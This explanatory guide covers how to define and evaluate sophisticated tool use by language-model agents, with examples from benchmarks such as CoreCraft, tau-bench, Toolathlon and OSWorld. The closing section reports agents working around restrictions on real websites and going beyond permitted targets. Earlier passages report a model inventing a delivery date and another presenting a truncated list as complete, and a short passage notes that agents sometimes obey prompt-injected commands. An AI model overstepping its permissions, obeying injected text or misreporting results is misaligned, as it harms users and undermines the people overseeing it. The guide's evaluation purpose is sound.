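# How to evaluate sophisticated tool use by language model agents

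## How a language model uses tools

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text in reply. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing. On its own, it can only write, so it can explain how to look up an order or send an email but cannot do either. A tool is a program outside the model that the model can request to run, such as a search engine, a database query or a code interpreter (which executes a piece of code and returns the output). An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing towards a goal. To test how well an agent does this over a long task, evaluators need to know fairly exactly what information the model and its tools exchange.

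### One call, step by step

To use a tool, a language model writes a request in a fixed format, and separate software runs the tool. This software, usually called the harness, also gives the model its instructions and tools and returns the results. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, starts from this division of labour.

First, the harness sends the model the user's message and a description of every available tool. Each description has a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The example below adapts the weather tool in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. It is in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data.

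```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns the current weather in one city.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The model doesn't see the tool's code, so even a capable model can fail if the description is vague. OpenAI's guide, *Function calling*, suggests checking whether a human intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. OpenAI places descriptions in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, where they use up part of the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. The company makes a "soft suggestion" to offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. For larger collections, it provides a search tool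 that the model can use to find and load others as needed.

Suppose the user wants to know the weather in San Francisco. The model's reply then contains a tool call, shown here with a shortened identifier from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "input": {"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "celsius"}
}
```

This is still only text. The harness reads it, finds the function with that name, runs it with those inputs and sends back the result:

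```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "15 degrees"
}
```

The identifier shows which call a result belongs to, since a model can write several calls in one reply. The harness then sends the model the original message, the model's request and the result. The model writes either another call or a final answer, and the loop continues as long as its replies contain calls. The loop can also stop for other reasons, such as a cap on the length of a reply or on the number of rounds. Evaluators need to check for these in the trajectory, the full record of messages, calls, results and final answer, because an agent that hits a cap halfway through a task can look much like one that could not do it.

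The harness reports failed calls to the model in the same way as successful ones. If the weather service is down, the harness returns an error message instead of the temperature and flags it as an error. Anthropic reports that if Claude leaves out a required input, it will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. So a run can contain several bad calls and still succeed.

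Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agent research, put the loop into mathematical form. Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$: everything the agent has observed so far, plus its earlier reasoning and actions. The agent produces some reasoning $z_t$ and then an action $a_t$, which is either a tool call or a final answer:

$$\pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

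Here $\theta$ stands for the model's trained parameters. The first factor is the probability of the reasoning given the history, and the second is the probability of the action given the history and the reasoning. The right-hand side doesn't include the true state of the environment (the files, databases, websites or simulated users that the calls read and change), so the agent's only information about its environment is what its calls have returned. If the agent misreads an early result, the misreading becomes part of the history for every later step. This is a major reason long tasks are harder than short ones.

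### Functions, servers, command lines and screens

The weather example is an ordinary function call, in which a programmer writes a function for one application and describes it to the model. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool-use traffic takes this form. For a few common tools, such as web search and code execution, the model's provider runs the code on its own servers and the application receives the results. This is convenient for a product but less so for a test, because the tester no longer controls what a search returns. Programmers can also limit the model's choice of calls. By default, an OpenAI model may make any number of calls or none, but one setting forces a call to a particular function and another forbids calls entirely. A test that forces a call can't measure whether the model would have chosen to make it.

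A model can write a small program that calls several tools, instead of calling them one at a time. The program processes the intermediate results and passes on only what the next stage needs. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes this method.

A function written for one application does not automatically work in another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) addresses this. It is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A company that runs an error-tracking service, for example, writes one MCP server for it, and any application that supports the protocol can connect. In the exchange described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application sends each server a `tools/list` request and receives descriptions much like the one above. It merges the lists from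 all its servers into one for the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the tool's name and inputs to the right server in a `tools/call` request. To the model, an MCP tool looks much like any other function.

The protocol changed substantially in July 2026. Each request is now independent, and servers no longer keep a session that stores information from earlier calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs to keep information between calls, it returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. In the documentation's example, the first call creates a shopping basket and returns its identifier, and every call that adds an item must include that identifier. This is about the simplest possible case of a dependent call, where the second step can succeed only if the model correctly uses what the first one returned.

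MCP also splits errors into two groups. A request that is malformed or names a nonexistent tool produces a protocol error, which models are less likely to be able to fix. A date in the wrong format or a violation of a business rule produces an execution error, with a message the model can use to correct its inputs and try again. Someone testing error recovery will mostly want execution errors.

A command line is a text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. Harnesses usually offer it as a single tool whose main input is the command to run. An agent can use that tool to run any program on the machine, so the number of tools in a test is a poor measure of what an agent can do in it. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for the command line, for file editing and for control of a desktop or browser, and it has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly these schemas.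 Claude calls these tools more reliably than home-made ones that do the same thing, which is one way the harness can affect a model's score.

Some software has no interface for programs, only windows and buttons. A model can operate such software through computer use, which means controlling the screen by mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* has 17 actions, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `scroll`. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a left click at the point [512, 742], measured in pixels from the top left corner. The harness performs the click, then sends a new screenshot that shows the result.

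Clicking is slow, so models often send several actions at once, such as clicking on a field, typing into it and taking a screenshot. The harness has to run these in order and stop at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click goes in the wrong place. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and recommends instructing it to inspect a screenshot after every step. Two alternatives avoid some of the clicking. The browser tool in Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* gives the agent a web page's structure as well as a screenshot. OpenAI's models can write short scripts that operate the interface, which suits work with loops and conditions. Filling in fifty forms might take hundreds of clicks or a single script, so the number of steps for the same task can vary greatly with the method.

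All these interfaces are vulnerable to prompt injection. Tool results enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions, so an attacker can place a command for the agent in a web page. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will in some circumstances follow such a command even when it conflicts with the user's request.

### Tools that read, compute or change something

The interface describes how a call travels. For an evaluator it often matters more what the call does when it arrives. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, sort tools by function into three kinds:

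- Perception tools read. They fetch information from the environment, like a clock or a lookup of a customer's record.
- Computation tools work something out without needing to touch the environment. A calculator is one, and so is a translation program.
- Action tools change something. They publish a post, move a robot or alter a file.

One tool can belong to several kinds. A search engine reads the web and also computes which pages match best. SQL, the standard language for database queries, covers all three kinds, since it can take a square root, list the names in a table or add a row. A single SQL command can also combine them by reading a table, counting its entries and storing the counts elsewhere. An evaluator therefore has to look at each call, not just the tool's label.

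An agent that issues the same refund twice loses someone money, while reading the same record twice only wastes a little time. A program can also inspect the effects of a change after the run, but a misread record may show up only in a wrong answer. Developers put most of their safeguards around changes. OpenAI advises that an agent ask the user for confirmation immediately before it deletes data, sends a message on the user's behalf or completes a payment, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. A test with a simulated user therefore has to specify who gives these confirmations, or a cautious agent will be left waiting.

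### From retrieval to reinforcement learning

Researchers were connecting language models to outside resources before agents were widely discussed. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the progression from retrieval-augmented generation, which supplied a model with relevant documents as it wrote, to WebGPT, a model that browsed the web for evidence to answer questions. In 2022 and 2023, much of the progress came from prompting, which left the model itself unchanged. ReAct, the best-known method of that period, had the model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result, and most agent loops still follow this pattern. But prompting was slow, and it was unreliable on complicated tasks. Toolformer was instead trained to use tools. It added tool calls to its own training text and learned from that text when and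 how to make them. Later projects used supervised training on example calls, in one case covering thousands of real web services.

Examples of correct calls teach a model little about what to do when a call fails. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks over many steps and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. With this method, ReTool learned when to use a tool instead of relying on its own knowledge, and Search-R1 learned to search better than models that had only imitated examples.

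### What agents do in late 2026

According to Granados, a model without tools suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out. By late 2026, agents routinely carry out those steps themselves. They search the web, run code, edit files, query company databases and click through websites. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell these abilities as ordinary parts of their platforms.

The main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to an announcement from Model Context Protocol, and the Python and TypeScript kits have each passed a billion downloads in total. Downloads are a loose measure of usage, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. A census of public MCP tools gives a closer view of what agents can do with them. The announcement also includes examples from individual companies. Users of the design program Figma have agents place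 generated work on its canvas for a team to refine. Engineers use Honeycomb to investigate faults in running software, and agents now make nearly 20% of all its interactive queries each month.

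## Decide what counts as sophisticated tool use

Researchers mostly agree on what a tool call is, but not on how much of the work around the call counts as tool use, or when tool use becomes sophisticated. An evaluator has to settle both questions before testing, because the same run can pass under one definition and fail under another.

One example comes from CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts that Surge AI built to train and test agents. In one task, dated 1 December, an employee asks whether a customer can still return a faulty computer. The shop accepts returns for 21 days after delivery. Gemini 3 Flash used a suitable tool to look up the right order, but the record gave only the status "delivered", with no delivery date. The model then stated that the computer had arrived on 5 November, a date it seems to have taken from the shipment's identifier, `ship-251105-676`,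 and drafted an email refusing the return. GPT-5.2 got the same record, called another tool and found the real date, 13 November, so the customer still had three days left. Surge AI published both runs.

### Where the literature draws the line

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "tool use" to mean calling a single tool. Under this definition, an evaluator checks whether the agent was right to call a tool, picked a suitable one and filled in the inputs correctly. Gemini's order lookup passes all three checks. Its mistake belongs under planning and reasoning, where the paper puts everything involving a sequence of calls. Evaluators often score planning by comparing the agent's calls with a reference sequence. Some draw the sequence as a graph, with tools as points and dependencies as lines between them, and count how many of the right lines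 the agent reproduced. Scoring against a reference can penalise an agent that finds a different route to the same answer.

Hu and colleagues draw the boundary much wider, with three levels of evaluation. The first level, correct calls, includes sequences in which one call's output becomes the next call's input, so some of what Mohammadi and colleagues call planning counts as tool use. The second is task completion, where Gemini fails because its answer is wrong. The widest is interaction, in which calls change the environment and the agent has to adjust as it goes. At this level, an evaluator would also check whether the refusal went out to the customer.

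In *ToLeaP*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) object to testing the parts of tool use in isolation. They reproduced existing benchmarks and found that the field usually splits tool use into planning, selecting a tool, calling it and writing the response. Training that improves the calls can damage a model's general understanding of language, yet the model's score would still rise on a benchmark that tests only calls. The narrow definition is still useful for finding out what went wrong in a run, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the agent will finish the job.

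### The CoreCraft hierarchy

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) put tool use at the bottom of five levels. They had twelve models act as a customer support agent in CoreCraft on 150 tasks written by people with customer support experience. The tasks ranged from counting a month's refunds to finding the cheapest fix for an order of incompatible parts. Agents could make as many tool calls as they liked. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's run) then compared each result with a rubric, a detailed list of criteria written by humans.

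In December 2025, GPT-5.2 came first with 61%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 had scored 57%, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and Nova 2 Pro 27%. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1 Pro, scored 19% and 4%. Expert evaluators read the failed trajectories and sorted them by type of failure, and the levels are based on this sorting.

| Level | What it covers | A failure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Giving a tool the right inputs and using its result | GPT-4o looked for high-priority tickets by entering "high" as the status, although the tool had a separate priority field |
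| 2. Planning | Breaking a task into steps and ordering them | Nova 1 Pro searched for orders of a recalled product by entering its name in the identifier field, without looking up the identifier |
| 3. Adaptability | Changing the plan after an unexpected result | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", stored as "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not carry the cards |
| 4. Groundedness | Keeping to the facts in the context | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
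| 5. Common sense | Drawing inferences that nobody has spelled out | GPT-5 read a refund request for a package that had already arrived and did not classify it as a return |

Weak models failed mostly at the first two levels and strong ones mostly at the last two. The levels are useful for describing failures, but the evidence for their order is thin. Ritchie and colleagues give examples and overall impressions, and leave counts per level to future work. They also observe that weak models rarely got far enough for common sense to matter. Part of the ordering is therefore automatic, because a run that breaks on its first call can't show whether the model lacks common sense.

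It is also hard to decide which level a failure belongs to. In one run listed under tool use, Nova 1 Pro entered the word "gold" where a ticket search expected a customer's identifier. Its failure in the product recall, listed under planning, looks almost the same. Both times it skipped the lookup that would have supplied the identifier. Surge AI called the hierarchy a first approximation in its original post and acknowledged that the levels overlap.

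These scores soon went out of date. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) reported results on a newer set of CoreCraft tasks, where a run passed only if it met every item in the rubric. GPT-5.2 scored 29.7%, about half its earlier figure, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30.8%. In April 2026, Surge AI's *Leaderboards* listed GPT-5.2 at 42.6% on a higher reasoning setting. By November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 77.4%, according to the CoreCraft ranking on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. Unless the tasks got easier, the best models now pass most of the tasks that the best models failed in February. An evaluator who defines sophisticated tool use as whatever leading models still get wrong would have to rewrite the definition every few months.

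### Demands that an evaluator can observe

A more durable approach is to list what a task demands of the agent and write a test for each demand. Eight demands recur in the literature, and CoreCraft has examples of most of them.

To test how well an agent chooses among many tools, an evaluator puts the right tool beside plausible alternatives and checks which ones the agent calls. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 had to price a PC build, it added up the prices of the parts and never tried the product search, which could have shown whether the shop sold the same configuration ready-built for less. If there are thousands of tools, the agent first has to search for one, and evaluators usually score how high the right tool ranks in the search results.

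To test whether an agent can chain dependent calls, an evaluator checks that each later call contains the right value from an earlier one. In one task, a customer asks whether either of two Vortex Labs graphics cards would work with the parts from her last order, and what she would pay. The agent has to find her customer record, use it to find the order, look up the cards, and then run a compatibility check on the cards and parts together. Random identifiers leave the agent almost no chance of completing these steps by guessing.

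Hidden state is whatever is true of the environment but missing from the tool results so far. A test must include some hidden state, and the evaluator compares the agent's answer with the full database. For example, CoreCraft's order search returns at most ten results per call and gives no warning when there are more. When asked for all of November's orders for one product, GPT-5.2 set a limit of ten in its search call, received exactly ten orders going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

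Sometimes the agent should ask for missing information. To test this, the evaluator removes something that no tool can supply and checks that the agent asks for it before changing anything. For example, if a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order", the agent should ask which one. The test also needs a version with only one open order, or an agent that always asks will get a perfect score. When2Call, one of the benchmarks in Hu and colleagues' survey, has models choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and doing neither. The CoreCraft leaderboard is badly suited to this test because each run is a single turn of conversation, so nobody can answer the agent's question.

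Testing whether a model declines to use a tool when it should requires tasks that don't need one. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has 250 of these alongside 750 tasks that do need a tool. In those 750, the tool returns a value deliberately different from the one a model is likely to remember, so an answer with the remembered value shows that the model skipped the tool or ignored its result. Whether a call is needless can also depend on the model. *Beacon* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, therefore has each model answer without tools first, then checks whether it uses them less on the problems it can already solve. In CoreCraft, an employee wanted product recommendations for a customer only if the customer did not yet qualify for a higher loyalty tier. GPT-5.2 correctly worked out that the customer did qualify, but then made 11 more calls and recommended products anyway.

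To test recovery from errors, Mohammadi and colleagues suggest injecting failures, such as an error message or an empty response, and measuring the share that the agent handles appropriately, for example by retrying, switching tools or explaining the problem to the user. Obstacles that occur naturally in a task can also test recovery. In another CoreCraft task, the agent had to find the most popular of four motherboards, but every search for orders hit the ten-result limit. GPT-5.2 said the count was impossible and referred the customer's question to a colleague. Opus 4.6 searched again for orders placed before the earliest one it had seen, and repeated this until there were no more results.

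The cleanest test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar tool compares its performance on tools it trained on with its performance on new tools from the same source. Chen and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on over 16,000 tools, and it still erred on the new ones more than 25% of the time. Current models are much stronger, so that figure is out of date, and they have trained on so much data that nobody outside the developer can know which tools are new to them. Evaluators can instead use a familiar-looking tool with an unusual rule in its description. For example, CoreCraft's knowledge base finds only exact strings of text, as its description states, so short search terms work best. GPT-5.2 tried nine searches, including "monitor resolution" and "refresh rate monitor", and found nothing, though "monitor" alone would have brought up the right guide.

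### Making a new tool

The last demand is making a tool, and most tests of it include an instruction to make one. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether models make tools without being told to. Its main environment is a game in which the agent has to open $n$ locked doors. Examining a door takes one action and gives the agent a random door's key, often one it already has, and a shard of some type. One pair of shard types combines into a machine that produces the key to any door the agent uses it on. The agent can win by discovering this machine or by examining doors until it has all the keys. Random letters stand for all the objects, so knowledge of other games doesn't help.

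The game allows a limited number of actions:

$$B = \lfloor 1.2\,(nH_n + n) \rfloor, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

Collecting every key at random takes $nH_n$ examinations on average, and opening the doors takes another $n$ actions. For ten doors this comes to about 39 actions out of a budget of 47, so the slow route is possible but risky.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues break the chance of success, $S$, into parts:

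$$S = C \cdot R \cdot E + G$$

Curiosity, $C$, is the chance that the agent at some point holds the right parts. Recognition, $R$, is the chance that it builds the machine if it holds them. Efficiency, $E$, is the chance that it wins once it has built the machine, and $G$ is the chance that it wins without building it. Each model played 180 games. Larger models generally won more often and had higher curiosity and efficiency, but their recognition was lower. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a large Qwen model built it less often than a small one.

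"Recognition" may be too strong a name for this number, though. It doesn't distinguish a model that overlooks the machine from one that suspects it exists but takes the slow route. For some combinations of doors and shard types, the slow route is the better choice. The game measures something closer to an inclination to build tools than an ability to build them. Testing the ability would require a version in which building is clearly worthwhile.

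*CreativityBench* (2026) tests the related skill of using an ordinary object as an improvised tool. Many models could name a suitable object but not the part of it that would do the job. An evaluator who accepts the object's name alone will overestimate these models' ability.

### Is this only general reasoning?

Liu and colleagues describe the core challenge of tool use as reasoning about when to use a tool, which one to select and how to call it. If tool use involves no other challenge, a test of it is a reasoning test that requires extra software.

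Comparisons across benchmarks give this objection some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large dimension behind the scores, called general capability, and a smaller one, of borderline statistical significance, that roughly corresponds to being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* cites conflicting results from other researchers, with one 2023 study finding a single general factor in language models and another finding three.

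These correlations can't settle whether tool use is a single ability, because developers tend to improve many abilities at once. Cases where a model is stronger in one ability and weaker in another are more informative. *D-CORE* (2026) compares Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering with xLAM2, a series specialised for tool use. The reasoning models were better at issuing several calls at once and at recognising when none of the available tools was relevant, but worse at complex tasks over many turns. A single ability would not produce this reversal. The Lomekwi results also suggest separate abilities, subject to the caveat about inclination. Even a single model can meet a demand in one task and fail to meet it in another. Opus 4.6 found its way round the ten-result limit, but in another task it searched the knowledge base six times without finding anything and never tried a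 broader term.

Still, the objection is right about many failures. GPT-5 made all the correct calls to retrieve the refund request and then misunderstood it. Chen and colleagues examined failed multi-turn runs by GPT-4o and a small Llama model, and found that over 70% came from missing a key clue. Getting GPT-4o to identify and recall such clues repaired up to 60.9% of its failures. These look like problems of reading and memory. An evaluator can check by giving the model the same tool results in one prompt, with no tools to call. If the answer is still wrong, better tool use would not have fixed it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) similarly tests whether tools let agents that work with images solve any additional problems, and whether the agents respond to the returned result or just to their own call.

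The separate demands also seem to have something in common. Mehta and colleagues trained a model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks, and its pass rate on unseen CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Some of what it learned carried over to other tasks. It gained 6.8 percentage points on Toolathlon, whose 108 long tasks cover 32 applications and are mostly unrelated to retail. It also gained on two other outside tests, but all three involve tools, so the improvement may be specific to tool use. The safest reading is that tool use depends heavily on general reasoning but includes skills that can fail on their own, and one overall score would hide those failures.

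### A definition to write down before testing

A usable definition has to rest on things an evaluator can check in the task or the trajectory. Here is one. A task calls for sophisticated tool use if it meets all four conditions:

1. The agent has at least ten tools to choose from, including at least one unsuitable tool that looks plausible.
2. Every successful route takes at least three calls, and at least two of these need a value that only an earlier call returns.
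3. The correct outcome depends on returned information that the model could not have remembered or guessed.
4. At least one call on the obvious route fails or returns something incomplete or misleading, and the available tools offer a way round it.

The agent succeeds if it reaches the required outcome without inventing any values or making any other changes. The thresholds of ten, three and two are judgement calls, and an evaluator could defend others, but it is important to fix the thresholds before seeing any scores.

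Asking for information, declining to use a tool, learning an unfamiliar tool, and making tools, which most office work doesn't require, should each have their own tasks and scores. The definition also leaves out expert knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.8% on CoreCraft but only 10.8% on Surge AI's test of professional tax work, even though it is the best model on that test. The two tests are also scored differently, but some of the gap is probably due to the tax knowledge the second one requires.

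The graphics-card task meets all four conditions. CoreCraft has 23 tools, the calls depend on one another, the model cannot know the customer's last order in advance, and the obvious search for the brand returns nothing. A question about today's weather meets only the third. The product recall is borderline because the obvious approach fails only when more than ten orders match, and the search then cuts off the list without warning.

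## Choose the domains and the test environment

All four conditions in that definition depend on the environment. The agent needs records to look up, plausible wrong tools to avoid and obstacles to work around. A fake weather function that always returns "15 degrees" provides almost none of these. An agent using a company's real email system would encounter all of them, but its mistakes would reach real customers. Most evaluators use an environment between these extremes. The options differ in how closely they resemble real work, how exactly a tester can repeat a run, how much they cost and how much harm an agent can do.

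### Mock functions

A mock function has the name, description and inputs of a real tool, but returns an answer the tester wrote in advance. Suppose the user asks whether Oslo or Madrid is warmer. The agent calls `get_weather` twice, receives 4 degrees and 15 degrees, and should answer Madrid. The calls don't change any data, so the tester has nothing to reset. A pass shows that the model picked the right function, filled in the inputs and compared two results.

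Tests with mock tools cost almost nothing, can't hurt anyone and return the same result to every model that makes the same call. However, a mock returns useful results only for the calls its author expected, so an agent fails if it tries a sensible route the author didn't think of. Some benchmarks don't run the calls at all and just compare a single call with the expected one. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) argues that a reliable test has to run the calls.

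The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the best-known benchmark of function calls. Its newer multi-turn tasks run the calls on small artificial databases, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 3.8 rounds of calls per task. In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues doubt that BFCL's rankings carry over to harder work. They cite reports from real-world use that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could beat GPT-4o on complex tasks with tools, although BFCL ranked the two quite differently. Usage reports are weak evidence, since people also choose models for price or out of habit. Still, mock tools are best kept for narrow questions, such as whether a model uses a returned value or its own memory.

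### Simulated businesses

τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates the customer service desks of an online shop and an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer.

In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the customer will exchange only the thermostat. The agent doesn't see these instructions and has to learn what the customer wants by asking. The shop's policy allows only one exchange call per order, so an agent that exchanges the thermostat first can't exchange the keyboard later.

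The harness loads a fresh copy of the database before each run. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. A pass shows that the agent understood the request, followed the policy and left the right records, but it is little evidence of how the agent would cope with an angry or confused person. Although every run starts with the same data, the conversation can vary because the language model simulating the customer may word its replies differently each time or leave out a detail that the agent needs.

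τ²-bench (Barres et al., 2025) extends the design with a new phone company domain in which the customer has tools too. If a customer's mobile data has stopped working, the agent can check the account, but only the customer can look at the phone, turn off aeroplane mode or switch on roaming. The agent has to talk the customer through the steps, and it passes if the simulated phone works at the end. Few other tool tests check whether an agent can get someone else to use a tool correctly.

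A simulated business takes considerable effort to build, but it costs little to run and no real money is refunded. It is less realistic than a real business mainly because it is smaller. τ-bench has 165 tasks in two domains, and according to Li and colleagues, no task spans more than one application. CoreCraft has more elaborate tasks but no simulated customer.

### Real applications behind MCP servers

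Office workers move between email, spreadsheets and databases all day. Toolathlon, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, imitates this with 32 applications and 604 tools, most of them behind MCP servers. In one task, the agent is a teacher's assistant:

1. It searches an inbox for submissions of the second homework assignment and downloads the attached Python files.
2. It runs each file to check for errors.
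3. It looks up the students' identifiers in a separate file.
4. It enters a grade of 10 or 0 for each student in Canvas, a system for managing courses.

If a student submitted more than once, only the latest version counts.

Resetting this task is harder than reloading one database. A realistic Gmail inbox would hold messages from hundreds of people, so every tester would have to register hundreds of Google accounts and restore the inbox before every run. Li and colleagues therefore replaced Gmail with Poste.io, an email server that runs on the tester's own machine, and replaced the online-shop platform Shopify with WooCommerce. They also run Canvas locally, with dozens of student accounts. For about two-thirds of the tasks, a script loads prepared data at the start of the run. Each task has its own container, an isolated package of software, so agents working in parallel can't overwrite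 one another's files.

A program written for each task then checks the result. The agent passes the homework task if the right students have the right grades, regardless of the steps it took. Some of the difficulty comes from the data rather than the instructions. In another task, the user asks the agent to update candidates' details from résumés and mentions that some positions may be closed. The agent has to work out the format from existing entries and find the list of open positions by itself.

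Toolathlon isn't perfectly repeatable because it uses some remote services, including Google Sheets and Notion, and a few tasks ask for live information such as train times or NVIDIA's current shareholders. The checking program looks up the current answer, so the score stays fair, but two runs a month apart are slightly different tests. Computer science researchers and senior undergraduates wrote the tasks, so the benchmark reflects their idea of what office workers want.

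MCP-AgentBench avoids the reset problem by leaving out servers that need resetting. Guo and colleagues started with 369 candidate servers, which three people spent a week filtering. They kept 33, with 188 tools, that were stable, worked in text and stored nothing between queries. This makes runs easier to reproduce, but it also removes most of the tools that change something, so an agent that would issue every refund twice could still score very well.

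The benchmark's queries are useful, though, because their structure lets an evaluator see which kinds of query an agent fails. The 600 queries are divided equally among six categories, based on whether a query needs one server or several and whether it needs a single call, several independent calls or a chain of dependent calls. In the original 2025 results, GPT-4o passed 47% of single-call queries on one server but only 9% of dependent chains across several servers. A judge model compared each final answer with a reference answer, so a pass shows that the agent found the right information.

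MCP-Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, is similar in purpose but larger. It has 1,000 tasks on more than 40 servers, according to Li and colleagues, and a typical task takes three to six rounds of calls. The environment starts from prepared data, and a judge model checks the agent's answer against a list of required facts. Here too, a pass is mostly evidence that the agent can find and combine information. Toolathlon is the better test of long chains of calls, because Claude Sonnet 4 needed nearly 27 rounds on its average task.

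The July 2026 change to MCP doesn't make resetting the test environment easier. A shopping basket that an agent created stays in the shop's database after the run, and the tester still has to delete it.

### Desktops and command lines

OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) tests computer use on a complete virtual machine. In one task, the agent has to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions, using the documents in a folder. Before each run, the harness restores a saved snapshot of the whole machine, which puts every file and window back in place. After the run, a program checks the spreadsheet's entries.

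A pass shows that the agent produced the right file, but not necessarily that it can use a mouse well, because it may have opened a command line and edited the file with a short script. An evaluator who wants to test mouse use has to block command-line access or read the trajectories.

Desktop tests are slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulated running time of roughly 40 minutes per task for the model on OSWorld 2.0. At that speed, a hundred tasks would take nearly seven hours, even with ten running at once. Toolathlon is much quicker. Li and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 108 tasks in about 70 minutes, also ten at a time, on a single ordinary server.

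In Terminal-Bench, the agent works through a command line instead of a screen. Each task comes with a container, an instruction and a set of tests. In one task, the agent has to set up a server that publishes web pages users upload through Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The tests then upload a page and try to open it, so a pass shows that the finished system works. To reset the task, the harness throws the container away and builds a new one.

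For Terminal-Bench, an evaluator should count as tools the programs that the agent can run from the command line. The harness offers far fewer than ten tools, so Terminal-Bench would fail the first condition of the definition above if only those counted.

Neither environment contains the specialised software that many companies depend on. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Ironclad, a maker of contracting software, are turning contracting workflows into tasks for training and evaluating agents. Working with the software's maker is probably the quickest way to get realistic tasks of this kind. But some tasks have to stay out of training, or a later score may mostly reflect practice on that one product.

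### The live web

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In one, the agent has to find the title of a conference paper, given a range of years and the universities where two of the authors were undergraduates. This requires searching through many papers and biographies, and the agent passes if it gives the right title.

Evaluators can't reset the live web between tests. Pages disappear, search engines change their rankings, and eventually someone posts the benchmark's answers. An agent that finds them passes without doing the research. Two models tested a month apart also get different search results, so a small difference between their scores may not reflect a difference between the models.

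ToolComp, an older benchmark, combines web search with calculation. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)* describes its 485 prompts, which fall into two groups. Models get 11 tools in one group and only Google Search and a Python interpreter in the other. About 85% of the prompts need at least three tool calls, and about a fifth need seven or more. Human annotators established the correct answers by checking a model's work step by step and correcting each wrong step before the model continued. In early 2025, the leading scores were just above 60%, and 19 models shared first place because their margins of error overlapped. A test of this size could not have separated them even if the content of the web had not changed.

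A tester can get some of the realism of live websites without the drift by running copies of them. WebArena, developed by Zhou and colleagues, includes a working shop, a forum and several other sites that run on the tester's own machines. The agent can place orders and write posts, and the tester can restore the sites afterwards. Testing research on this week's news requires the live web, and the tester should save every page the agent reads so that others can check the result.

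### Keep test runs away from real systems

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

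After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation for a similar problem. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products. OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra, but testers shouldn't assume that this result will hold in a different environment.

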